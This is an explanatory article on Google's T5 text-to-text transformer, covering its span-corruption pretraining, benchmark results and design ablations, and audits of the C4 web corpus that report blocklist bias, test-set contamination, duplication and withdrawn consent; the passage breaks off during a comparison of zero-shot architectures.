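# T5: Google's text-to-text transformer, the C4 web corpus and the models that followed

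## What T5 is and how it turns every task into text

T5, short for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, is a family of five language models that Google released in October 2019, ranging from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google also released their training text, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which is about 750 gigabytes of English web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) presented both, though most of the paper reports controlled experiments on how best to train a model of this kind. The models are called "text-to-text" because in all of those experiments they receive a string of text and produce a string of text, whatever the task.

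### Tokens, transformers and pretraining

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. T5 has a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Raffel and colleagues built it from ten parts English text to one part each of German, French and Romanian, because they planned to test translation into those three languages. Because the vocabulary is fixed, the model can only handle the languages its builders chose in advance.

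Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, a vector. T5 is a transformer, a type of neural network that dates from 2017 and first proved itself in machine translation. Its central operation, self-attention, replaces each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of the vectors in that sequence:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The network computes the weights wᵢⱼ from the vectors themselves, so the vector for a pronoun can draw heavily on the noun it refers to. T5 has two stacks of such layers. In the encoder, which reads the input, every position can draw on every other position. In the decoder, which writes the output, wᵢⱼ is zero whenever j is greater than i, because the later tokens do not exist yet. Each decoder layer has a second attention step that draws on the encoder's result. The decoder then computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One token is added to the output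 and fed back into the decoder, and this repeats until the output is complete. Most large language models since 2020 instead have a single stack, which treats input and output as one sequence.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of unlabelled text through an exercise such as filling in missing words. In fine-tuning, it trains further on examples of a particular task with the correct answers attached. Labelled examples cost money, and many tasks have only a few hundred or a few thousand. Pretraining helps most on these tasks. When Raffel and colleagues tested a model with 220 million parameters, pretraining raised its average score on the SuperGLUE benchmark from 53.0 to 71.4. On English-to-French translation, which has a huge training set, the model scored 39.8 with or without pretraining on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

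GLUE and SuperGLUE were the main benchmarks of the period. GLUE, from 2018, has nine English tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above an estimate of 87.1 for non-expert humans, so Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled a harder set of eight tasks in *SuperGLUE*. In one task, the system is given a premise such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose the likelier cause, that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. In another, it must decide whether "board" has the same sense in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows. Other tasks involve answering yes/no questions about a passage and working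 out what a pronoun refers to.

Each benchmark's score is the unweighted average of its task scores, out of 100. SuperGLUE's smallest task, with 250 training examples, therefore counts as much as one with 101,000, although scores on small tasks are noisy. When Raffel and colleagues trained the same model ten times from scratch, its scores on that task had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and they cautioned that variation this large makes the averages harder to compare.

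### Why the methods of 2018 and 2019 were hard to compare

GLUE scores rose quickly. Wang and colleagues list 66.5 for a system based on the early pretrained model ELMo, 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT, 80.2 for Google's BERT and then 88.4 for XLNet, all within little more than a year of the benchmark's release. The cause of the rise was much less clear, because each new method came with its own corpus, often a private one, and its own training budget and settings. A gain that a team credited to a new objective might have come from more text or more careful tuning.

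Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, showed how large this problem was by finding that BERT had been undertrained. They kept BERT's main training task, filling in masked words, but trained for longer, in bigger batches, and on over 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. They also dropped a secondary task of predicting whether two passages belong together. The resulting model scored 88.5 on GLUE, level with XLNet, which was trained with a different objective.

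In *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, Google's plain-language account, Roberts and Raffel (2020) describe the same problem as the background to T5: progress had been so quick that it was hard to tell which improvements mattered or how they combined. The T5 team therefore fixed one reasonable baseline and changed one thing at a time. For this, tasks such as classification and translation had to share the same model, training loss and way of producing answers, which the text-to-text format allows.

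### Writing tasks as text

Roberts and Raffel point out that BERT-style models can output only a class label or a span of their input. These models therefore suit classification and some question answering, but they cannot write a translation or a summary. T5 outputs a sequence of tokens for every task, and a short prefix on the input specifies which task to perform.

For translation, the input is "translate English to German: That is good." and the target, the string the model should produce, is "Das ist gut." For summarisation, the input is a news article with the prefix "summarize:". For classification, the target is the label written as a word. In MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, the model must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For the premise "I hate pigeons." and the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity.", the input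 is the prefix "mnli" followed by the premise and hypothesis, and the target is "entailment".

The training loss is then the same in every case. For an input x and a target with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

that is, it raises the probability of each correct token given the input and the correct tokens before it. A one-word label and a four-sentence summary differ only in the number of terms in the sum.

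Tasks with numerical answers fit this format less naturally. STS-B, also part of GLUE, involves rating the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, which would ordinarily call for a model that outputs a number. Most of the human scores came in steps of 0.2, so Raffel and colleagues rounded every score to the nearest step and wrote it as a string. A score of 2.57, for example, became "2.6". There are 21 such strings between 1 and 5, which turns the regression problem into a choice among 21 classes. The drawback is that the training loss no longer measures the distance between numbers. If the correct score is 2.6, the loss is not designed to penalize 4.4 more than 2.8. The harm appears to be small. The largest T5 model reached a correlation of 93.1 with the human scores, against a previous best of 92.7, although its size makes it impossible to tell how much a purpose-built numerical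 output would have helped.

The pronoun puzzles needed more changes. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.", the question is who "they" are. In SuperGLUE, each example includes a candidate noun, and the model has to label it true or false. Raffel and colleagues instead put asterisks around the pronoun and trained the model to write out the noun, here "The city councilmen". Examples labeled "false" don't give the right noun, so they have no target string, and the researchers had to drop roughly half of the training set. They added about 1,000 examples from another dataset to compensate. At test time, they counted the model's answer as a match if its words were a subset of the candidate's words, or vice versa.

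T5 generates free text, so it could in principle answer "hamburger" to an entailment question, whereas a conventional classifier with three outputs always picks one of the three. Raffel and colleagues scored any such output as wrong, along with any STS-B answer that was not a number between 1 and 5. They reported that they never saw an invalid label from any of their trained models. This is reassuring for tasks a model was trained on, where the same few labels recur throughout the training data, but it isn't evidence about tasks the model meets for the first time. Raffel and colleagues also found that the exact wording of the prefix had little effect, though they did not test this extensively.

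Other researchers had already tried to handle many tasks in a single format. The Natural Language Decathlon of 2018 phrased ten tasks as question answering, and OpenAI's GPT-2 produced summaries when its input ended in "TL;DR:". T5 differs from the Decathlon in using short prefixes and allowing a separately fine-tuned copy of the model for each task, and from GPT-2 in relying on fine-tuning. The format is practical because a new task needs only new pairs of strings. Roberts and Raffel describe adding trivia questions with no passage to consult, which the model must answer from what it retained from pretraining. The largest T5 gave the exact answer to 50.1% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard collection, and 34.5% in Natural Questions, a harder one.

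### Span corruption

Pretraining is also text-to-text. T5's pretraining task, span corruption, removes short stretches of text from a passage and trains the model to write the missing pieces. Raffel and colleagues illustrate the basic idea with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week," in which every word is a single token.

Suppose a random draw selects "for", "inviting" and "last". The first two are neighbours, so one sentinel token, a special token that marks a gap, replaces both of them. A different sentinel replaces "last". With the letters X, Y and Z standing for sentinels, the training pair is:

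- Input: Thank you X me to your party Y week.
- Target: X for inviting Y last Z

Each sentinel is unique within the passage, so it shows which gap each piece of the target fills. The final Z marks the end of the target. The original text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data.

In this simple version, each token is equally likely to be removed, independently of the others. For the final T5 models, Raffel and colleagues chose whole spans directly. They fixed the share of tokens to remove and the number of spans, then drew random span lengths that added up to that share. The same sentence might then lose "for inviting me" and "your party last", leaving "Thank you X to Y week." as the input.

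Their numerical example is a passage of 500 tokens with 15% of the tokens removed in 25 spans. The lengths follow by counting:

- Tokens removed: 500 × 0.15 = 75
- Mean span length: 75 / 25 = 3
- Input length: 500 − 75 + 25 sentinels = 450
- Target length: 75 + 25 sentinels + 1 closing sentinel = 101

The obvious alternative is to have the decoder write out the entire original passage, a target of 500 tokens. With a target of 101 tokens, the decoder processes about four fifths fewer tokens, and the encoder's input is also a tenth shorter. Computation in the decoder's self-attention falls even further, to about 4%, because it grows with the square of the length and (101 / 500)² is about 0.04.

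Removing tokens independently would shorten the target less. At a rate of 15%, the neighbours of a removed token are usually kept, so the 75 missing tokens would fall into about 64 separate gaps and the target would be about 140 tokens long. The fill-in-the-blank variants that Raffel and colleagues tried scored similarly, so speed was a large part of the reason for removing spans.

### The five models and their results in 2019

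Google trained T5 in five sizes. The table compares their test scores with the best published results of October 2019 and with estimates of human performance. The last column gives BLEU scores for English-to-German translation.

| Model | Parameters | Layers per stack | GLUE | SuperGLUE | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 million | 6 | 77.4 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Base | 220 million | 12 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 30.9 |
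| Large | 770 million | 24 | 86.4 | 82.3 | 32.0 |
| 3B | 2.8 billion | 24 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 31.8 |
| 11B | 11 billion | 24 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 32.1 |
| Previous best | – | – | 89.4 | 84.6 | 33.8 |
| Humans | – | – | 87.1 | 89.8 | – |

The three largest models have the same number of blocks. The 3B and 11B versions get their extra parameters mostly from much wider feed-forward layers, the part of each block that processes every position separately. Google widened these layers because its chips are most efficient at large matrix multiplications.

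Raffel and colleagues trained each model for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences of 512 tokens per step, or roughly 1 trillion tokens in total. BERT had used about 137 billion. Most of the text came from C4, mixed with labelled examples from the benchmark tasks. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each GLUE and SuperGLUE task, so the 88.9 in the table is an average of the scores from several specialised copies.

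Google released the code, the corpus and the trained weights for all five model sizes. This let other researchers repeat the work or build on it, as they later did with the instruction-following Flan-T5.

By Raffel and colleagues' count, T5 achieved the best result to date on 18 of 24 tasks, in every case with its largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. It used single models on GLUE, where most of its top rivals were ensembles, which pool the answers of several models. On SuperGLUE it beat the previous record by more than four points and finished 0.9 short of the human score. It was well ahead of humans on the two reading comprehension tasks, which led Raffel and colleagues to suspect that the scoring there favours machine-made answers. But on the cause-and-effect and pronoun tasks, where humans score 100%, it reached 94.8% and 93.8%. Neither benchmark separates leading models any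 longer. Google's T5 + Meena (90.2) and Microsoft's DeBERTa (90.3) passed the human SuperGLUE score a day apart in January 2021, as Endicott reported in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI counted even GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as saturated.

T5 set no records in translation. It scored 43.4 in French against a record of 43.8, fell 1.7 points short in German and scored 28.1 in Romanian against a record of 38.5. Greater size did little to help, and German scores barely changed between 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Raffel and colleagues offered two explanations. T5's unlabelled text was all English, so the models had to learn to write the other languages from the translation examples alone. Most of the record-holding systems also used back-translation,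 which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating text in the target language back into the source language. Raffel and colleagues wrote that scale and English-only pretraining may not be enough to match such methods. The German comparison is not quite fair, since the record-holder had a much larger set of translated sentences to learn from, but they did not rely on this to explain the gap.

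## How C4 was filtered from the web and what audits found in it

Common Crawl is a public archive of scraped web pages, released in regular snapshots. A month's snapshot holds about 20 terabytes of text, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. To make C4, Raffel and colleagues filtered the April 2019 snapshot with a short list of automatic rules, some of which delete a single line and others the whole page.

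### The rules, applied to one page

The first rule keeps only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, which removes most menus and headings. The filter also removes lines with fewer than three words and pages with fewer than five sentences. It removes any line with the word "Javascript", because it is usually a warning to switch Javascript on. It removes the whole page if it contains any word from a blocklist of "bad" words, the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose. If the same three consecutive sentences occur more than once in the corpus, the filter keeps one copy. Finally, it keeps only pages that a language detector gives a probability of at least 0.99 of being English.

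Here is how an invented page from a sexual health clinic would fare:

| Text on the page | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours and prices | No closing punctuation | Line dropped |
| Please enable Javascript to book online. | "Javascript" | Line dropped |
| Get tested. | Fewer than three words | Line dropped |
| Chlamydia is a common infection. Most people who have it notice no symptoms. | None | Kept |
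| A urine test can detect it. Results take about a week. Antibiotics cure most cases. | Repeated three-sentence span | Kept, unless the corpus already has a copy |
| People catch it by having sex without a condom. | Blocklist ("sex") | Whole page dropped |

Without its last line, the page would have exactly five sentences and would stay in C4. If one of those sentences contained "lorem ipsum", the filter would still remove the page.

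The script that builds C4, hosted by Hugging Face, runs the steps in a slightly different order. It discards repeat copies of the same web address, cleans the pages and applies the blocklist, removes repeated text, and then checks the language. It also sets aside one page in a thousand as a validation set, used to test a model on pages it was not trained on. A Dutch adaptation of the cleaning code, also on Hugging Face, includes two details missing from the published rules. It drops lines about cookies and site policies, and it looks for curly brackets only in lines that have already passed the punctuation and length rules. A line of code that contains a curly bracket but ends in a semicolon is therefore removed without causing the whole page to be discarded.

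### Whether the filters helped

Raffel and colleagues pretrained their 220-million-parameter baseline model on each of six text datasets for about 34 billion tokens, then fine-tuned every version on the same tasks.

| Pretraining text | Size | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 71.36 |
| C4 without the filters | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 68.04 |
| C4, news sites only | 35 GB | 83.83 | 72.38 |
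| Filtered pages shared on Reddit | 17 GB | 84.03 | 71.40 |
| Wikipedia | 16 GB | 81.85 | 68.01 |
| Wikipedia and books | 20 GB | 83.65 | 73.24 |

Leaving out the filters lowered the SuperGLUE score by 3.3 points, even though the unfiltered text was eight times larger. The benefit of cleaning may be greater than that, since the unfiltered text had still gone through the English check, which catches some gibberish. Raffel and colleagues wrote that the unfiltered text did worst on every task, though Wikipedia alone scored slightly lower on SuperGLUE.

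A model pre-trained on Wikipedia and books scored 1.9 points higher on SuperGLUE than one pre-trained on C4, mostly because of one reading task, MultiRC. Many MultiRC passages come from fiction, and the exact-match score rose from 25.78 to 50.93. MultiRC is one of eight tasks and exact match is half of its score, so this gain accounts for about 1.6 of the 1.9 points. News text had a similar effect on ReCoRD, a reading task about news articles, where exact match rose from 68.16 to 73.72. Text that resembles a task helps with that task, but this is little use to someone who wants one model for everything. Narrow sources are also small. Only about 2 gigabytes of C4 came from pages on a list of links popular with Reddit users, and Raffel and colleagues had to go through twelve months of Common Crawl to collect 17 gigabytes.

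None of this shows which of C4's rules improved the corpus. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, including Raffel, tested the rules separately in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) while building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They had noticed that models trained on C4, though it was much smaller, scored higher than models trained on a draft of FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a short description. They applied C4's rules in various combinations to the April 2019 snapshot and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each filtered version.

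Applying all the tested rules together matched C4's HellaSwag score. The punctuation rule gave the biggest gain on its own, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other rules combined did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%. The curly bracket rule removed 2.8% of tokens, and the rules on "lorem ipsum", Javascript and site policies removed less than 0.5% each.

Penedo and colleagues kept every rule they had tested except the punctuation rule. They replaced it with a milder one that drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of the tokens. With two more rules, against duplicated lines and very short lines, FineWeb outperformed C4 while discarding less text. The comparison of single rules used one benchmark and fairly small models, so it is better evidence of how much text each rule removes than of how much the rule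 helps a large model. It also leaves out C4's most disputed rule, the word blocklist. FineWeb does not use one and excludes adult sites by their web addresses instead.

Dolma, a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, also uses some of C4's quality rules but adds a classifier for toxic text, according to Penedo and colleagues. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb and so inherits the same selection of rules. A newer approach uses a model to judge pages, which makes it possible to select for qualities that C4's rules cannot detect because they check only the surface of a page. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a large language model, grade 460,000 pages for educational value, and trained a small classifier on the grades to sort the rest. The text that passed came to 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of them scored 37% on MMLU, a test of school and professional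 knowledge, and 57% on the science questions of ARC. A model trained on the same amount of FineWeb scored 33% and 46%.

### Where the text came from

Google's release of C4 took the form of scripts, which cost thousands of dollars to run. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, put a finished copy online and carried out one of the first detailed audits. They prepared three versions, so that others could see what the filters had removed:

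| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

A document here is the text of one web address. The audit's introduction mistakenly gives a figure of 365 million domains. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, counted 15.9 million domains in C4.

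C4's largest source was Google's patent site, and another patent site was in the top ten. Wikipedia, newspapers such as the New York Times, and open-access scientific publishers also ranked high. But when Washington Post journalists analysed C4 in 2023, they found that the 1,000 largest domains held only 8% of the tokens, as they recount in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. They then obtained all 15.7 million domains on the Allen Institute for AI's list and sorted about two thirds of them into categories. Many of the rest were no longer online. Willison (2023), a programmer, reported that the Post's search tool ranked Willison's blog 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens.

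More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English. Google's site machine-translates such patents, and some older patents were scanned from paper, so C4 contains errors from both translation and scanning. Dodge and colleagues treat this share as an upper limit for machine-translated patents, because many offices also accept translations from the applicant. They did not measure machine-written text on other sites.

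C4 represents the world's English speakers very unevenly. Dodge and colleagues sampled 175,000 of its web addresses at random and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Some of the gap probably comes from sites hosted outside the country where they are written, such as a Lagos site that rents space in an American data centre.

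### Test questions in the training text

If a benchmark's test questions are in the pretraining text, a model may score well by remembering them. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches with several test sets, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They found that C4 contained some of the reference answers for some writing tasks, including 15.5% of the summaries of news articles in XSum and 24.9% of those in a set of short Reddit summaries.

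For GLUE, the share of test inputs that also appeared in C4 ranged from 1.8% to 53.6%, but the matches did not include labels. Both extremes came from QNLI, a task that pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. Dodge and colleagues also took phrases from copies of GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets on GitHub, searched for them in the unfiltered crawl and checked the hits by hand. They found no classification test set with its answers attached. T5 therefore probably did not memorise GLUE answers from C4, although exact matching would miss a reworded copy. Dodge and colleagues give no figure for CNN/Daily Mail, the summarisation test in the T5 paper, whose articles also come from the web.

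### What the blocklist removed

The blocklist came from the picture agency Shutterstock. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, it has over 400 words, and Shutterstock's engineers wrote it to clean up search suggestions. The agency's notes, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, call the choice of words subjective and give the test behind it: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Withholding a search suggestion does little harm, but C4 dropped the entire page if it contained a word on the list.

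The blocklist removed about 30 million documents, which made up 8% of the documents that had passed the other filters but contained 21% of the tokens. The removed documents were on average about three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. Among words for groups of people, those for sexual orientation raised the likelihood of removal the most. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

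The removal rates also differed sharply by dialect. A classifier assigned each document to one of four varieties of English. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were classed as White-aligned and 0.07% as African American English. These figures need care because the classifier was trained on 60 million tweets and US census data for the places they came from, and web pages are longer and more formal. It may also have classed some explicit pages as African American English because of their slang, which would inflate the 42%. Dodge and colleagues did not try to establish who wrote the pages, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

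Google built T5's vocabulary from text that the blocklist had already filtered, so "sex" has no token of its own and the tokenizer splits it into "s" and "ex".

### Offensive and slanted text that stayed

The blocklist removed a lot but also missed a lot. The Post's journalists spent days going through domain names in C4 that contained slurs, obscenities and references to porn. A list of single words also cannot catch hateful writing that avoids those words.

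Dodge and colleagues also tested for ethnic bias by putting 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned for question answering. In one, the model had to choose whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver, though the text gave no basis for deciding. Among 15 ethnicities, the model's answers were especially favourable to "Jewish" and especially unfavourable to "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" are positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap is smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The model's bias is in the same direction as the gap in C4, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. Showing one would require training a model on text with the gap removed, and UnifiedQA could also have picked up the bias from its question-answering data.

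### Repetition and duplicates

C4 is so large that Google's baseline model never saw the same page twice. To test how much this mattered, Raffel and colleagues trained models on smaller samples of the corpus, repeating each sample to keep the total at 34 billion tokens. With about 537 million tokens repeated 64 times, the SuperGLUE score was 72.03, no worse than with the full corpus. At 256 repeats it was 69.97, and at 1,024 it was 64.76. With about 8 million tokens repeated 4,096 times it fell to 59.29, not far above the 53.0 of a model with no pretraining. The training loss kept dropping as the samples shrank, a sign that the models were memorising them. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that a smaller model trained on 100 million tokens of C4 did best at 59 passes, with or without extra deduplication.

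Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that many passages recurred thousands of times in C4, despite its rule against repeated three-sentence spans. One 61-word passage about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times. It is only two sentences long, which would explain why the rule missed it. Other duplicates were templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates, which exact matching misses. Near-duplicates of other documents made up 3.04% of C4's documents, and 7.18% of its tokens lay in stretches of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere. About 4.6% of the validation set had a near-duplicate in the training text, which inflates the scores of models that memorise.

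Lee and colleagues then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without the duplicates and had each generate 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass over the original corpus, 1.9% of the model's output was long verbatim copies of training text. For models trained on deduplicated data, the share was 0.1% to 0.2%, and they predicted new text about as well or better. All the models were decoder-only, so the exact rates may not carry over to T5, and the researchers did not test them on tasks such as those in SuperGLUE.

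Removing more duplicates can make a corpus worse, though. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all 96 snapshots at once, the oldest ones lost up to 90% of their text, and the text that remained was worse than the text removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Models trained on data deduplicated one snapshot at a time performed better.

### Withdrawn consent and C4's present use

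The Post's journalists also counted 200 million copyright symbols in C4. The count indicates how widely copyright is claimed in the corpus, but not whether training on the text is lawful. Many site owners have since objected more directly, through their terms of service or through robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers a site wants to keep out. Reputable crawlers obey robots.txt, although the law does not compel them to. Longpre and colleagues traced both for some 14,000 domains from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, sites that completely barred at least one major AI developer's or web archive's crawler held about 1% of C4's tokens. By April 2024 they held about 5%, and over 28% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, with news sites prominent among them. Terms of service that restrict crawling or AI use covered about 45% of the corpus, give or take some 15 points.

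These restrictions came years after the 2019 crawl and do not remove anything from existing copies of C4. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes the same problem in CommonPool, a collection of images and captions from Common Crawl. About 353,000 robots.txt files on its source sites named Common Crawl's crawler, and the study suggests that the owners added the entry after Common Crawl had archived their pages. A new corpus collected by crawlers that respect robots.txt files and filtered by C4's rules would contain less news and more text from shops and organisations.

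The Allen Institute for AI still offers C4 for download, along with a version without the blocklist and the multilingual corpus mC4. The dataset has an open licence, but Common Crawl's terms apply to the pages themselves. Penedo and colleagues count 172 billion tokens in C4, about 1% of FineWeb, so it is small as the main text for a large model today. They noted in 2024 that it was still common in training mixtures, such as the first Llama's. Developers seldom publish their mixtures, so C4's share in the models of 2025 and 2026 is unknown. It is more visible as a basis for comparison and a source of rules. *GneissWeb* lists C4 among the corpora that FineWeb outperforms, and NVIDIA's data-cleaning software has a module for boilerplate with C4 in its name, *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4*.

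## How Google chose T5's design and how the choices have held up

To choose T5's design, Raffel and colleagues tested variants of their 220-million-parameter baseline, each with one component changed. They pretrained and fine-tuned a model for each variant, as in their tests of C4. The baseline's pretraining task was the simplest form of gap filling, which removes 15% of tokens independently of one another.

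Google's researchers ran the baseline ten times to measure how much scores varied by chance, and assumed that every variant would vary as much. The standard deviation was 0.235 points on GLUE and 0.416 on SuperGLUE. They treated scores within two standard deviations of the best as ties, so a SuperGLUE difference below about 0.8 points means little.

Changing one factor at a time can miss good combinations. A pretraining task that does worse than another at 220 million parameters might do better at 11 billion, and the best task for one architecture may not suit another. Raffel and colleagues acknowledged this, but testing every combination was beyond their budget. They did test combinations of architecture and pretraining task, and the results show why such tests matter.

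### Two stacks or one

An encoder-decoder has about twice as many parameters as a decoder-only model that takes the same compute to run. For a task with 400 tokens of input and 100 of output, a decoder-only model with 12 layers puts all 500 tokens through those 12 layers. An encoder-decoder with 12 layers per stack puts the 400 input tokens through the encoder and the 100 output tokens through the decoder. Each token still passes through 12 layers, but the model stores 24 layers of weights. This comparison ignores the decoder's attention to the encoder's output, which makes up about 10% of the parameters, but Raffel and colleagues measured nearly identical times per training step for the two designs.

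A decoder-only model can handle text-to-text tasks if the input and target are joined into one sequence, such as "translate English to German: That is good. target: Das ist gut." In a plain language model, no token can attend to later ones, even within the input, so the vector for "That" carries no information about "good". A prefix language model lets input tokens attend to the whole input but keeps the restriction for the output.

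The table gives SuperGLUE scores after pretraining on either gap filling or next-token prediction. For every model except the plain language model, next-token prediction meant generating the rest of a passage from its first part.

| Architecture | Parameters | Relative cost | Gap filling | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 220 million | 1 | 71.36 | 64.29 |
| Encoder-decoder, shared weights | 110 million | 1 | 70.73 | 63.50 |
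| Encoder-decoder, half the layers | 110 million | ½ | 68.42 | 64.06 |
| Prefix language model | 110 million | 1 | 68.11 | 64.86 |
| Plain language model | 110 million | 1 | 55.02 | 56.51 |

Google chose the encoder-decoder with gap filling. Its extra parameters account for little of its lead, because sharing weights between the two stacks lowered the score by only 0.63 points, a difference within the noise. Reading the input in both directions mattered far more. When both were trained with gap filling, the prefix language model scored 13 points above the plain one, although the two are the same size and need the same amount of computation. The plain language model's best score, 56.51, was only 3.5 points above that of an encoder-decoder with no pretraining.

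The encoder-decoder had no advantage over the prefix language model when both were pretrained with next-token prediction, so the case for using it depended on the pretraining task. Raffel and colleagues wrote that gap filling always gave better results than next-token prediction, but the plain language model's SuperGLUE scores are an exception.

### The pretraining task

They next compared three pretraining tasks on the encoder-decoder. A version of BERT's task, in which the model sees a passage with 15% of its tokens masked or altered and writes out the original, scored 69.85 on SuperGLUE. Next-token prediction scored 65.27, and putting shuffled tokens back in order scored 58.47. On translation, next-token prediction did about as well as BERT's task. The SuperGLUE score for next-token prediction is about a point higher than the 64.29 in the table above, which appears to come from the same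 set-up, so single runs may vary by about that much.

Most variations on gap filling made little difference. The baseline's version, which writes only the missing pieces, scored 71.36 on SuperGLUE. Leaving out the sentinels, so that the model had to notice where words were missing, lowered SuperGLUE to 68.67 but raised GLUE by more than a point. Almost all of the GLUE gain came from a task on judging whether sentences are grammatical, which requires a similar skill.

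The share of tokens removed also mattered little up to 25%. GLUE scores were 82.82 at 10%, 83.28 at 15% and 83.00 at 25%, then fell to 81.27 at 50%. SuperGLUE scores varied more, from 69.55 at 10% to 71.36 at 15%. Google kept 15%, the rate BERT used. Removing whole spans with an average length of three tokens, as in the final T5 models, raised the SuperGLUE score to 72.53. An average length of ten lowered it to 70.44.

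Raffel and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had to change every weight. Adding small trainable layers and freezing most of the rest scored at most 64.30 on SuperGLUE. Unfreezing the model gradually, from the top layers down, scored 70.79. T5 therefore updates all its weights in fine-tuning, the option that needs the most computation.

### Four times the compute

For their experiments on scale, Raffel and colleagues asked how a developer should spend four times as much computing power:

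| Use of the extra compute | SuperGLUE | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 71.36 | 26.98 |
| 4 times the training steps | 74.72 | 27.08 |
| 4 times the batch size | 74.64 | 27.07 |
| 2 times the size, 2 times the steps | 77.18 | 27.52 |
| 4 times the size | 78.04 | 27.47 |
| Ensemble of 4 separately trained models | 71.74 | 28.05 |

Using extra computation for a larger model gave the best SuperGLUE results, though doubling both model size and training length came close. The ensemble barely improved SuperGLUE scores but did best on summarisation and on translation into German and Romanian. A larger model or an ensemble also needs more computation every time someone uses it, whereas training a small model for longer adds computation only during training.

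To separate the effect of T5's design from that of more training text, Google's researchers trained the baseline on as many tokens as T5. Its SuperGLUE score rose from 71.36 to 73.90. T5-Base, which has the same size and training length but includes the other changes, scored 75.64. In this comparison, training on 32 times as much text added 2.5 points and the other changes added 1.7. Those changes included span corruption, but also labelled examples in pretraining and separate fine-tuning for each SuperGLUE task, so the 1.7 points do not measure the effect of span corruption alone. Model size had a much larger effect than either. On the official SuperGLUE test, the 11-billion-parameter model scored 12.7 points more than T5-Base.

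### From fine-tuning to prompting

All these scores come from fine-tuned models. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers increasingly wanted a single model that could carry out a task from a written prompt, with few or no examples. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) repeated the architecture comparison for this use. The team, which included T5 co-creators Raffel and Adam Roberts, trained decoder-only models with 4.8 billion parameters and encoder-decoders with 11 billion on 168 billion tokens of C4, using similar amounts of computation for each.

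After next-token pretraining alone, the plain decoder-only model averaged 44.2% on about 30 zero-shot tasks, the prefix language model 43.5% and the encoder-decoder 39.9%. Guessing would score about 33%. Span corruption was even less suitable for direct prompting. An encoder-decoder pretrained that way scored 34.6% halfway through training, barely above chance.

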